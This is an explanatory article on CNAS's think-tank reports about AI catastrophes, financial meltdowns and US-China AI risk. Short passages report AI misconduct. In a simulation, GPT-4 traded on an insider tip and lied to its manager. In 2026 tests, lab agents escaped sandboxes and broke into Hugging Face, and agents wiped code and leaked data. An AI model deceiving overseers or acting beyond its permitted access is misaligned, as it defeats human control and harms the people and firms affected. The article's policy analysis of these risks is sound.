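# CNAS scenarios of frontier AI crises, catastrophes and international instability

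## CNAS and its work on AI crises

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies national security and defense policy. Since 2021 its researchers have published a series of reports on how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, an accident or a war, especially between the United States and China. The reports cover nuclear false alarms, engineered pathogens, cyberattacks, AI agents that escape their operators' control, and a race between two superpowers to build human-level AI. They are mainly for US officials, and generally describe what could go wrong and recommend what the government should do about it.

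### The institution

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007, by its own account to "reclaim the pragmatic center" in the national security debate. In 2009 Flournoy took the top policy job at the Pentagon, and Campbell took charge of East Asia at the State Department. Robert Work, who ran the center in 2013 and 2014, later became deputy secretary of defense. Flournoy has since returned to chair the board. These moves between CNAS and government give CNAS authors readers in high office. They probably also shape what the authors look for, since a crisis in these reports is usually something a state has to manage.

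CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists 45 to 50 full-time employees and a budget of $13.6 million for fiscal year 2023. The money comes from foundations, corporations, individuals and government contracts, and CNAS accepts it on the condition that the center keeps full control over what it publishes. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the claims in a report are those of its authors, and other CNAS reports may disagree.

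The same page lists seven research programs, and CNAS (2026) announced another, on national security law, in February 2026. Four programs share the AI work: Technology and National Security; Defense; Indo-Pacific Security; and Energy, Economics and Security. Researchers in the technology program wrote the reports on catastrophe, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the Indo-Pacific program, wrote or co-wrote three reports on rivalry between the nuclear powers. Paul Scharre, now executive vice president, worked on autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon before he joined CNAS and has been part of the AI work since its early years.

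### The project and its names

The earliest of the reports came out of CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, an initiative on how AI might change the distribution of power among states and the character of war. The initiative included the AI and International Stability Project, which brought together academics, business people and officials to study how AI would develop and affect relations between countries. It also had a task force led by Work and Sarah Sewall, a former State Department official. The research agenda covered crisis stability, which in strategic studies means the degree to which neither side in a crisis has a strong reason to strike first. It also covered what CNAS called the security dimensions of AI safety, which soon became its own project.

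CNAS launched that project, AI Safety and Stability, on August 17, 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT (CNAS, 2022). Its three lines of work were preventing and containing catastrophic AI failures, improving how the Defense Department checks its AI systems, and "compute governance", the use of control over advanced chips and data centers to influence who can build powerful AI. In the announcement, Scharre called the technology "powerful but brittle". The earlier work had mainly been about relations between states. This project focused mainly on defects in the AI systems themselves, although the announcement also included a warning that one country's military choices could unsettle those of every other country.

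By December 2025 the name had changed again. CNAS (2025) was calling the work the AI Security and Stability Initiative when it announced three new hires, among them Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy in a State Department technology office. The US government had made a similar substitution that June, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, its present title, the project has five lines of effort:

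- risks from advanced AI capabilities, including cyber operations, biological weapons, nuclear stability, the financial sector, AI agents that escape control, and the US-China competition itself
- compute governance, now with the stated aim of preserving American advantage and leverage
- the Pentagon's processes for making military AI safe and trustworthy
- Chinese decision-making on AI, and the dangers it creates for the relationship with Washington
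- economic tools, such as export policy, for influencing how AI develops and spreads

Catastrophic failure is no longer a separate item in the current project's list. It is now one of several groups of risks under the first item, while China and economic competition have gained items of their own. This is a shift in emphasis, since the 2022 project already dealt with rivalry and the current one still covers misalignment. It helps explain why the 2026 reports devote much more space to Chinese AI than the 2024 primer did to any single country.

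Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the project and the 2024 primer. It recorded a grant to CNAS of $5,149,398 over three years for work on AI policy and governance.

On November 10, 2026, CNAS opened an AI Policy Lab, which it described as a major expansion of its AI research in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The lab draws on the same programs and many of the same people. The research team listed on CNAS's *AI Policy Lab* page also includes outside adjunct fellows. One of them, Michael Sellitto, is head of global affairs at Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI systems. Such ties give CNAS technical knowledge, but they also mean that some of the experts behind the work have a stake in its recommendations.

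### The reports

AI crises are a small part of what the center publishes: CNAS's *Reports*, its catalogue, held 672 publications in early 2025. The main works on the subject, in order of appearance, are these:

- January 2021: Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *AI and International Stability*, describe a war that no government chose, and propose confidence-building measures, meaning steps short of a treaty, such as hotlines, that make such a war less likely.
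- 2023: Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *China Is Flirting with AI Catastrophe*, warn of an AI disaster that begins in China.
- July 2023: Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, with Noah Greene, in *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI*, describe a confrontation between the two countries that military AI makes more dangerous.
- June 2024: Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, in the primer *Catalyzing Crisis*, describe AI catastrophes, events grave enough to demand the highest level of state response.
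- August 2024: Drexel and Withers, in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*, consider an attacker who uses AI to make a biological weapon.
- February 2025: Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, in *Averting AI Armageddon*, describe a nuclear crisis among the United States, Russia and China in which AI adds to the danger.
- September 2025: Caleb Withers, in *Tipping the Scales*, examines a surge of cyberattacks that follows if AI helps attackers more than defenders.
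- November 2025: Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, consider a government that meets a serious AI threat without having prepared for it.
- August 2026: Jacob Stokes, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), examines the strain on US-China relations if one or both countries build AI with human-level abilities.

Remler's *Red Lines*, summarized in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), assesses the dangers of Chinese AI systems in absolute terms, regardless of how they rank against American ones. CNAS's *Featured Reports* include Scharre's *The AGI Moment* (September 21, 2026). *Sovereign Agents* (2026), which CNAS lists among the new lab's research, starts from a series of real incidents. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reported that some of their agents had escaped their confined environments during tests of their cybersecurity skills. Before these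 incidents, CNAS authors had been writing about hypothetical failures of this kind for years.

### What a "scenario" is in this work

Most of CNAS's AI reports use causal pathways, historical analogies or what-if questions. Few tell a story with dates and characters, in which a particular lab makes a particular mistake and the consequences unfold month by month, and few give a probability for a crisis. CNAS also runs wargames, in which teams play out a conflict.

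A causal pathway is a chain of steps from an AI capability or failure to a crisis. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2023), Stokes and Sullivan built their 2023 report on five pathways by which military AI could undermine stability between the United States and China. For example, in a pathway based on a risk that CNAS (2026) raised in March 2026, a military trains a system to win tactical engagements but not to avoid escalation. In a tense standoff, the system then makes a move that the other side takes for the start of an attack.

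Setting out a pathway step by step lets critics challenge each step separately, but a series of plausible steps may still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pathway has four steps and that each has an even chance of following from the one before. The whole pathway then happens about 6 percent of the time. With five such pathways, all independent, the chance that at least one is completed is roughly 28 percent, so a long list of individually doubtful pathways can still be a reason to worry. These results depend on the probability of each step and on whether the pathways are independent, and readers must judge both for themselves when a pathway is presented without probabilities.

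Writers who use historical analogies consider whether AI could produce something similar to a past disaster or near miss. Greene, writing in *Lawfare* in 2023, used the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false, which an automated launch system might not have done. Drexel and Kelley compare today's rivalry over AI with the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

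Historical analogies are useful because they draw on real events. The Petrov case shows that warning systems can fail and that a person can catch the failure. Its relevance to AI depends on how a government uses the technology. If AI only sorts data for an officer who still has time to think, the officer can do what Petrov did. The case is much more relevant if AI makes the decision for him or leaves him almost no time to make it.

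*Superpowers and AGI* is a what-if exercise. Stokes assumes that human-level AI emerges, without judging whether or when it will, and examines how the competition between the United States and China would play out and what choices and risks each side would face. Forecasts about the pace of AI affect how urgent the question is, but they cannot refute his answer. The test of his answer is whether governments in that situation would be likely to act as he expects.

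### Basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. CNAS experts used the term this way in 2023, when they advised the White House science office on "foundation" models, which are large systems that people can adapt to many uses. A system at the frontier in 2023 was well behind it by 2026, so a warning about frontier AI in an early report concerns weaker systems than the same warning in a later one.

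CNAS uses *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, to mean AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. This definition does not specify which tasks count or whose performance sets the level, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a system qualifies. For example, CNAS now describes the best systems as close to surpassing human experts in mathematics, coding and science, but a system could do that and still fail at work that an ordinary office employee finds easy.

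*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of objectives that its developers or operators did not intend. CNAS gives the example of a simple game in which developers train an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which is always at the far right. When the developers later move the coin, the agent runs past it to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right, but nobody could have known this during training because going right always led to the coin. A military system could have the same fault. If every exercise rewards winning the engagement, developers cannot tell from the exercises whether the system would also try to limit a conflict.

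*Loss of control* means that operators can no longer reliably direct, stop or correct an AI system. Misalignment can lead to loss of control but doesn't always. The agent in the coin game is misaligned, but its developers can switch it off whenever they like. Operators can also lose control of a system whose objectives were fine, for instance because an intruder has hijacked it or because it acts faster than they can follow.

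*Inadvertent escalation* is the growth of a crisis or war through accident, misreading or machine speed, without either side choosing it. A malfunction such as a false missile warning can start it, but so can systems that work as designed. Two patrol systems could each follow their instructions exactly, respond to each other's movements with slightly more forceful ones, and bring their governments close to fighting before any officer noticed. Better testing of each system on its own might miss this danger, because it comes from how the two interact and neither country can test the other's system.

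## The 2024 primer on AI catastrophes

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) for national security officials trying to follow two public arguments about AI. One was about harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and the other was about whether AI might one day end humanity. Drexel and Withers thought officials were overlooking a third group of dangers, including AI-assisted bioterrorism, a nationwide financial collapse and an unintended nuclear exchange. A month later, Drexel and Scharre discussed these dangers in CNAS's online panel *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security* (2024) with officials from the Departments of Homeland Security and State and a congressional staff director.

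Drexel and Withers defined the word "catastrophe" and sorted the things that could lead to one into four groups, which they call dimensions of AI safety. They did not try to predict which catastrophes were most likely. In their view, that depends on how people build AI into high-risk fields such as finance and the military, and in 2024 this had barely begun.

### The scale of severity

Drexel and Withers complain that people often use "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably. To separate the two, they place crises on a scale of how well a state can respond.

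| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| Emergency | Local authorities manage the crisis. |
| Disaster | Regional authorities manage the crisis. |
| Catastrophe | The highest levels of the state have to respond, and at first they mismanage the event or cannot manage it at all. It causes large losses of life or economic vitality. |
| Existential event | The event overwhelms every state. Humanity dies out, or civilization collapses for good. |

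On this scale, the same event can be a disaster in one country and a catastrophe in another. Suppose a faulty AI system shuts down three banks for a week. In a country with hundreds of other banks, most people can still pay for food and most employers can still pay wages. But if the three banks hold nearly all of a small country's deposits, its government faces a national crisis within a day or two.

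For an official, this is partly an advantage. The official can tell from the level who has to act, and the definition implies that preparation can make a crisis less severe. The small country, for example, could keep its crisis from becoming a catastrophe by setting up a backup payment system. But nobody can be sure of the level until the response has succeeded or failed. The word "mismanaged" also makes a government's competence part of the definition. That matters for the primer's claim that AI catastrophes are especially likely to start in China, because the claim rests partly on Beijing's record of handling crises badly.

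Several small events can also add up to a large one. When a disaster strikes one part of the United States, other regions send help. An AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once, as Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out, and then there might be little help to send. The country as a whole could be unable to cope, even if each region's losses might be no larger than in an ordinary disaster.

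A catastrophe in CNAS's sense can also be confined to one country, so a financial collapse limited to the United States could qualify. RAND (2024) used a higher threshold in its assessment for the US government, which covered "global catastrophic and existential risk" over the next 30 years from AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Estimates from one body of work therefore should not be applied to the other.

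### The four dimensions

The first dimension is new capabilities. A capability is dangerous if it could help someone do serious harm, for example by designing a pathogen. It is emergent if it appears as developers make a model larger, though they neither planned nor predicted it. It is latent if the model already has it but nobody has found the prompt or tool that brings it out. Latent capabilities make it hard for developers to prove through testing that a model has no dangerous capabilities.

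The second dimension covers technical failures, including misalignment, loss of control, and specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats its purpose. It also covers robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working in conditions unlike its training, and calibration, which is the match between its confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right about nine times in ten when it is 90 percent sure. The dimension also includes adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to make the system fail, and explainability and interpretability, which concern whether people can find out why a system produced a particular output.

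The third dimension covers what happens when an organization builds AI into a larger system. Many of the problems come from the people who work with the AI. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines it in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defenses. Operators can also trust a system too little and ignore a correct warning.

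The *lumberjack effect* is that the more of a job a machine does, the better the results are on a normal day and the worse they are when the machine fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. One cause is deskilling, the loss of abilities that people no longer practice; enfeeblement is the same loss across a whole society. Another is that people stop paying attention when their job is mostly watching. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes both causes and gives the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. An operator had to confirm its actions, which was supposed to guarantee safety, but it burned patients anyway. Operators need recent practice to take over when a machine fails. Automation bias calls for a different remedy, because operators who believe a wrong output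 need a reason to doubt it.

*Tight coupling* means that the parts of a system affect one another so quickly that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are especially prone to accidents that get out of control. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if a professor leaves, the other departments carry on teaching. Perrow did not classify AI, but Reason magazine applied his criteria and grouped AI with nuclear power plants and space missions. Language models were complex from the start, and *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* points out that they became more tightly coupled when OpenAI let ChatGPT operate other software through plugins. The paper proposes breaking an AI's work into smaller steps and asking a person for permission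 between them. This takes time, and people often use AI to save time.

Tight coupling does not explain every failure of a complex machine. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), specialists knew about the error and had already written a patch, but nobody made it a priority because they did not expect operators to leave the computer running for so long. Looser coupling would not have solved this problem, which required the patch.

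The last three items in the primer's third dimension are eroded sensitivity to operations, emergent behavior, and release and proliferation. Staff can lose their sense of what a process is doing from moment to moment. Emergent behavior arises when parts that work well alone produce something unexpected together. Once a model is released and thousands of people have copies, its developer cannot take it back.

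The fourth dimension is the conditions under which people develop AI. Companies and countries in a race have reasons to skip tests. Some have poor safety cultures, so employees who see a problem don't report it, and the industry may spend too little on safety research. Drexel and Withers also list "engineering memory life cycles", in which a profession learns from a failure and then forgets the lesson as the people who remember it retire. Social resilience is a society's ability to absorb harm and adapt. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note that societies usually do adapt to new risks, and give the rise and fall of pedestrian road collisions as an example. How reassuring this is about AI depends on how long adaptation takes and how much damage happens first.

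Other researchers divide the subject differently. One scheme reviewed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the headings societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and another uses misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance. The primer has no heading for misuse. It covers terrorists' use of AI under new capabilities and proliferation, but has no category for their motives and resources, which is a gap for anyone estimating how likely an attack is. However, the primer covers ordinary organizations that make mistakes with AI while trying to do their jobs much more fully than either scheme's headings suggest.

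### A financial meltdown from AI trading

Drexel and Withers expect that catastrophes will usually come from several of these problems at once. They describe a possible financial meltdown caused by AI trading, which is a good test of this expectation because part of it has already happened.

On May 6, 2010, at 2:32 p.m., a trader's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 9 percent in about ten minutes, according to IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025). Goehmann's *AI and stock market* (2025) puts the loss at nearly $1 trillion, more than 200 times the value of the order, and says the market took over half an hour to correct itself.

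US regulators later found that the order did so much damage because the program sold at a rate tied to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the spiral. The program had followed its instructions, so nothing had malfunctioned in the usual sense.

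Prices recovered from the flash crash the same afternoon without a government rescue, so it was not a catastrophe on the primer's scale. The program also followed simple rules, unlike today's AI. The crash is still a precedent for automated traders pushing one another into selling. So is the stock market crash of 1987, which the blogger Yves Smith, in an introduction to Danielsson and Uthemann's *AI Financial Crises* (2024), blames on portfolio insurance, an early form of automated selling. For a catastrophe, the losses would have to last long enough to spread to banks, employers and pensions. Each of the four dimensions suggests a way AI could cause that.

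New capabilities could make a panic faster. If depositors and lenders fear that a bank will fail, those who withdraw first lose the least, so every institution wants a system that reacts sooner than its rivals'. If they all have fast systems, they may all withdraw within minutes. In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Danielsson lists AI management of liquidity, the cash institutions keep available, as one of four weaknesses in the financial system, and expects it to make the next crisis "faster and more vicious". The director of the Systemic Risk Centre in London told Moore, in *AI Trading Risks "Swift and Vicious" Crises*, that central banks without the latest technology might react too slowly. Danielsson has been the centre's director, so this should not count as a second, independent opinion.

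Technical failures could make the systems sell when they shouldn't. A model trained mostly on calm markets may misread a panic with high confidence. In *Could AI Trigger the Next Financial Crisis?*, Foucault warns that self-learning trading models can behave unpredictably. A model can also understand the rules and break them. The Future of Life Institute's *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a stock tip in a simulation and told it that trading on the tip would be illegal. As the pressure to make a profit increased, GPT-4 traded on the tip anyway and then lied to its simulated manager. The experiment shows that a model can do this under pressure, but not how often one would do it in a real bank with compliance staff and trading limits.

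Integration determines whether one firm's mistake spreads to the others. Danielsson also warns of a monoculture, in which banks and their regulators rely on the same few AI models. They might then misread a shock in the same way, and the banks might all try to sell the same assets at once. Automation bias would make staff slow to question the models. The lumberjack effect would then make it hard to work without them, because traders who hadn't priced a loan by hand for years would have to do so during a crisis.

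AI could also reduce coupling, and GARP's *Evolving AI Threats* (2024) argues that it is already helping to do so in finance. This could happen if AI helped firms find different strategies, so that they did not all own the same assets and have to sell them at the same time. The disagreement is about whether AI makes traders more alike or more varied, which regulators could investigate before any crash by checking how many firms use the same models and how similar their trades are in a bad week.

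In the example, the conditions of development matter well before the crash. A bank that delays its system for six months of testing may lose business to one that doesn't. Gary Gensler, the former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 that AI would cause a financial crisis unless regulators acted soon. Frazier (2024) found in *Selling Spirals* that they had largely ignored him. Researchers may also be failing to record near misses that engineers could learn from. According to Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, the International Monetary Fund linked a plunge in Japanese and US shares on August 5, 2024, to algorithmic trading, but the existing databases of AI incidents left it out.

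The subject has since received more official attention. In December 2025, advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, published a report on how AI interacts with existing sources of risk, which they summarized in Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025). The meltdown example is plausible because each of its parts resembles something that has happened in markets or in a laboratory. Its weak point is the step from a sudden fall to a lasting one, since buyers came back within the hour in 2010 and exchanges can halt trading. But a trading halt doesn't stop people from withdrawing money from a bank, so a bank run is a more worrying version of the meltdown than another crash in share prices.

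### Information during a crisis

Drexel and Withers claim that AI could worsen a crisis it did not start. AI tools can degrade what they call public information ecosystems, making it harder for a state to cope. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) likewise lists synthetic media (realistic fake video, images and sound) among the existing dangers that AI makes worse. On a scale that sorts crises by response, a weaker response could turn a disaster into a catastrophe even if the original damage stayed the same.

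For example, a fake video of the finance minister announcing that the government will freeze all accounts tomorrow could start a bank run. If the public has already seen many fakes, some people will think the minister's denial is fake too. Software that detects the fake video may not do much to convince them, because they also have to believe whoever announces the result.

A lack of information can also be dangerous. In a passage that Hot Air (2022) reproduced, Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, imagined a small failure that cuts off all communications. People panic, economic activity stops, and the continuing lack of information leads to further mistakes. A government that expects only fakes might prepare to correct them online, which would be useless with communications down.

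The primer's summary suggests that AI could make emergencies worse, but it doesn't give enough evidence to show that it does. Rumors have always spread in emergencies, so researchers would have to show that AI-made falsehoods change what people do more than ordinary rumors would, or that they delay officials' decisions. AI could also help in a crisis, for example by translating evacuation orders within seconds.

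### The judgment of 2024

In June 2024, Drexel and Withers judged that deep-learning systems, the kind behind ChatGPT, did not yet directly and significantly change catastrophic risk in any one domain, "at least not in any obvious ways". This wording left room for indirect effects, small effects spread over several domains, and effects that nobody had noticed. Drexel and Withers added that AI might pose real catastrophic risks in the years ahead, some perhaps soon, and saw the time before then as a chance to make the technology safer before people relied on it.

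By 2026 there was much more to worry about. RAND has listed cases of AI agents hacking other agents within firms, leaking sensitive information and wiping companies' code. That July, during a test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* discusses an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

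None of these incidents was a catastrophe by the primer's definition, since companies and local authorities could deal with them. But the 2024 judgment was about risk, which can rise for years before a catastrophe happens. The incidents count against that judgment because they show AI systems doing damage on their own, in ways their operators did not want, though they do not show that a national catastrophe has become likely. In 2026, the judgment is best read as a description of the systems of its time, with newer evidence considered separately for each hazard.

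### Which harms should come first

Many people who study AI think governments should deal first with the harm it is already doing. *To Avoid AI Catastrophes, We Must Think Smaller* (2023), an article from The Messenger carried on CNAS's website, makes a version of this argument. It opens with MegaSyn, an AI drug-discovery tool that researchers used to generate thousands of designs for new chemical weapons within hours. The article argues that lawmakers were busy with long-term risks from the most capable models and were leaving tools like MegaSyn unchecked.

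A month earlier, CNAS had posted a Foreign Affairs article (2023) with the opposite emphasis. It also used a story from chemistry, but to support the case for worrying about powerful AI in general. Researchers asked an AI system for the recipe for ibuprofen, then found that it would also help with a chemical weapon from the First World War and nearly agreed to make sarin, a nerve gas.

The two articles have more in common than their conclusions suggest. A mass poisoning with a weapon designed by MegaSyn could easily be a catastrophe on the primer's scale. "Smaller" in this argument refers largely to the AI, a specialized tool that rules written for the largest models would not cover. The articles differ in practice on which systems to regulate, and a government that took both seriously would test narrow scientific tools as well as general ones.

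The objection is stronger when the present-day harm is small in each case, such as an unfair decision about a loan. Drexel and Withers do not deny that such harms matter. They reply that catastrophic risks are overlooked because they fall between the two more prominent debates, and that these risks are especially the business of national security officials. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to study accidental war instead of loan applications, but a weaker one for Congress, which has to divide money and attention between the two. In their reply, they give no way to compare a million small injustices with a modest chance of one catastrophe.

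*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI's promoters of using a supposed arms race with China to discard the strict methods engineers have long used to decide whether a nuclear plant or a weapon is safe enough. It cites Drexel's 2023 essay with Kelley as an example. In a summary of the paper, AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to replacing tested safety standards with vague terms such as "capabilities" and "alignment." The primer uses both terms as headings or issues. But it also takes tight coupling, operator trust and safety culture from older research on accidents, and Drexel and Withers argue that understanding the risks would help the United States compete. The criticism is fairer as a warning about how others might use such work than as a description of the primer.

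The primer's other boundary, between catastrophic and existential risk, has become harder to defend. Drexel and Withers put catastrophic risks first because they are less speculative and the AI capabilities that could cause them are closer. CNAS (2024) added in its announcement that they are more likely. That is almost true by definition, since anything that ended civilization would also count as a catastrophe, but being more likely does not settle which risk deserves more effort. To take invented numbers, a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills one million people means 100,000 expected deaths, while a 0.1 percent chance of one that kills all eight billion means 8 million. Drexel and Withers could answer that nobody knows whether the second probability should be 0.1 percent or a thousand times less, and that officials at least know how to prepare for a financial crisis.

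Some of the people who build AI now give much higher figures. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic put the chance that superintelligent AI destroys humanity in double digits, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). These are personal estimates that can't be checked against past cases. But they make it harder for officials to dismiss existential risk as a distant debate, because the researchers work with the most advanced systems.

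Others reject the premise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this does not require drastic intervention. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport calls OpenAI's behavior before the Hugging Face attack negligent and treats the attack as typical of the harms to expect soon. So a person can dismiss superintelligence and still worry about reckless companies and dangerous accidents. This supports Drexel and Withers's point that officials can prepare for a catastrophe without first settling the argument about human extinction.

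Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, argues that smaller AI harms could interact and together amount to a catastrophe. For example, fraud might weaken trust in banks, job losses might reduce tax revenue, and fake news might discredit the government, until the state could not handle an ordinary recession. The primer's scale would count only the final recession. However, the primer's fourth dimension leaves room for the earlier damage, under social resilience, so an official who used the whole primer would have a reason to care about fraud and fake news years before the crisis.

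## The claim that China is an outsized source of AI catastrophe risk

In CNAS's 2024 primer, Drexel and Withers wrote that perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risks they studied was the "outsized likelihood" that an AI catastrophe will start in China. Drexel had made the case a year earlier with Hannah Kelley, and did so again in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report on the moral and political stakes of the US-China competition over AI. The case combines a causal argument with historical analogies but includes no probability estimate. It mainly concerns accidents, so it would apply even if Beijing meant no harm.

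### The argument

Drexel and Kelley (2023), in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, rely on five premises:

- The Chinese government is pushing for speed. It wants China to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and some of its earlier rushes ended in disaster.
- Chinese officials mishandle crises, because reporting bad news can cost them their positions.
- The state censors news of accidents, so the country doesn't learn from them. Drexel and Kelley call this "disaster amnesia".
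- The public is unusually optimistic. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.
- A challenger that is trying to catch up takes greater risks than the country in the lead.

They conclude that the danger of AI accidents "is most severe in China."

Haste, optimism and the wish to catch up would make an accident more likely, while bad crisis management would make it worse. Censorship could do both by slowing the spread of lessons from past accidents and warnings about future ones. But the argument also depends on Chinese developers having systems that can do catastrophic damage. Drexel and Kelley anticipated the objection that they might not, and replied that China could steal or copy advanced American models, modify them, and perhaps strip out their safety features.

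Even then, the number of accidents would also depend on how many risky uses of AI each country has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a risky use is three times as likely to go wrong in China, but that American companies have ten times as many risky uses. Most accidents would then begin in the United States. The five premises cover how careful China is and how well it copes, but not how much dangerous AI is in use there.

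### How well the premises hold up

China is under pressure to adopt AI quickly. Under a 2025 initiative called AI Plus, Beijing wants the government and the whole economy to use it. According to Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, more than 20 large state-owned industrial companies, including the oil company Sinopec, began to integrate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025. That left very little time to learn how the model might fail in a setting such as a refinery. But the United States is in a hurry too, and Drexel's first recommendation in *Promethean Rivalry* is that Washington expand its lead "more aggressively". The pressure in China also changes over time. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a policy that has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China saw its own technology and economy.

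Chinese developers are also behind. Remler estimates that their systems have trailed the American frontier by roughly 3 to 12 months over the past two years, and he quotes a cofounder of the developer Zhipu as saying that the gap may be widening. The evidence that this makes them reckless is weaker. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry. A company that wants to sell cheap, efficient models has less reason to skip tests to match the largest American one. Remler thinks people exaggerate this difference, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all aim for AGI.

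The premise about catching up also complicates CNAS's own advice. If a country that is behind takes more risks, a bigger American lead could make China more dangerous, as Drexel and Withers acknowledged in the primer. Yet Drexel said in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that chip restrictions were worthwhile because they limited China's access to the most dangerous capabilities. Both claims could be true, because the restrictions could weaken Chinese systems while also tempting Chinese companies to cut corners with the systems they have. Drexel did not estimate which effect was larger.

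Public optimism is the weakest premise. Kelley told Webster that optimism alone doesn't necessarily make China more dangerous, and that she was worried about its causes. One of those is censorship, so the survey adds little to the premise about censorship. The people Ipsos surveyed also don't decide how long companies test their models. Drexel and Kelley mention surveys of engineers at American labs, which are more relevant, but for China they rely on a remark by Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive, who said Beijing would accept risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians."

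The premise about censorship is much weaker for AI models than for trains. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage. But Chinese developers release many of their best AI models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, and the authorities can't get rid of a model that thousands of foreigners have downloaded.

Remler reports that when Chinese developers moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the share of harmful biology questions that Tencent's models refused in a test fell from 98 percent to 6 percent. For ByteDance's models, it fell from 96 percent to 7 percent. Refusal rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop. The developers did let safety slip, as Drexel and Kelley would expect, but public embarrassment seems to have worked on them too.

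### Chernobyl, the Great Leap Forward and COVID-19

Drexel and Kelley open with Chernobyl. While the world worried about nuclear war, a flawed design, operator mistakes and official bungling caused the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War at a Soviet power plant. This is a good analogy for their point that a military rivalry can distract people from accidents. It is less convincing as proof that authoritarian states are the main source of catastrophes. Less than two years earlier, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in India, a democracy. Drexel and Kelley's own warnings about AI include the 2010 flash crash in American markets and NotPetya, Russia's 2017 cyberattack on Ukraine, which spread around the world.

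The nuclear comparison can also support the opposite policy. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI's promoters are using the arms race to discard nuclear-era safety standards. If so, the lesson of Chernobyl applies to any country that lowers its standards to win the race.

The Great Leap Forward was Mao Zedong's attempt to collectivize farming and force rapid industrial growth. An estimated 30 million people starved between 1959 and 1961, and Drexel and Kelley blame much of this on officials who covered up the early signs of failure. Something similar could happen with AI if Beijing ordered every hospital to use it and hospitals reported success whatever the results. AI Plus makes that easier to imagine. But the famine resulted from a policy the state imposed on the whole countryside, so it is weak evidence of whether a software company will test its models.

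COVID-19 is the closest of the three analogies. Doctors recorded the first case in Wuhan in December 2019, but the government did not acknowledge the risk of human-to-human transmission until January 20, 2020. By then, according to Drexel and Kelley, seven million people had left the city. China had spent $850 million on public health after the 2002 SARS outbreak to prevent another cover-up. This is a reason to be cautious about its new AI safety institutions, which could also fail if officials are afraid to report bad news.

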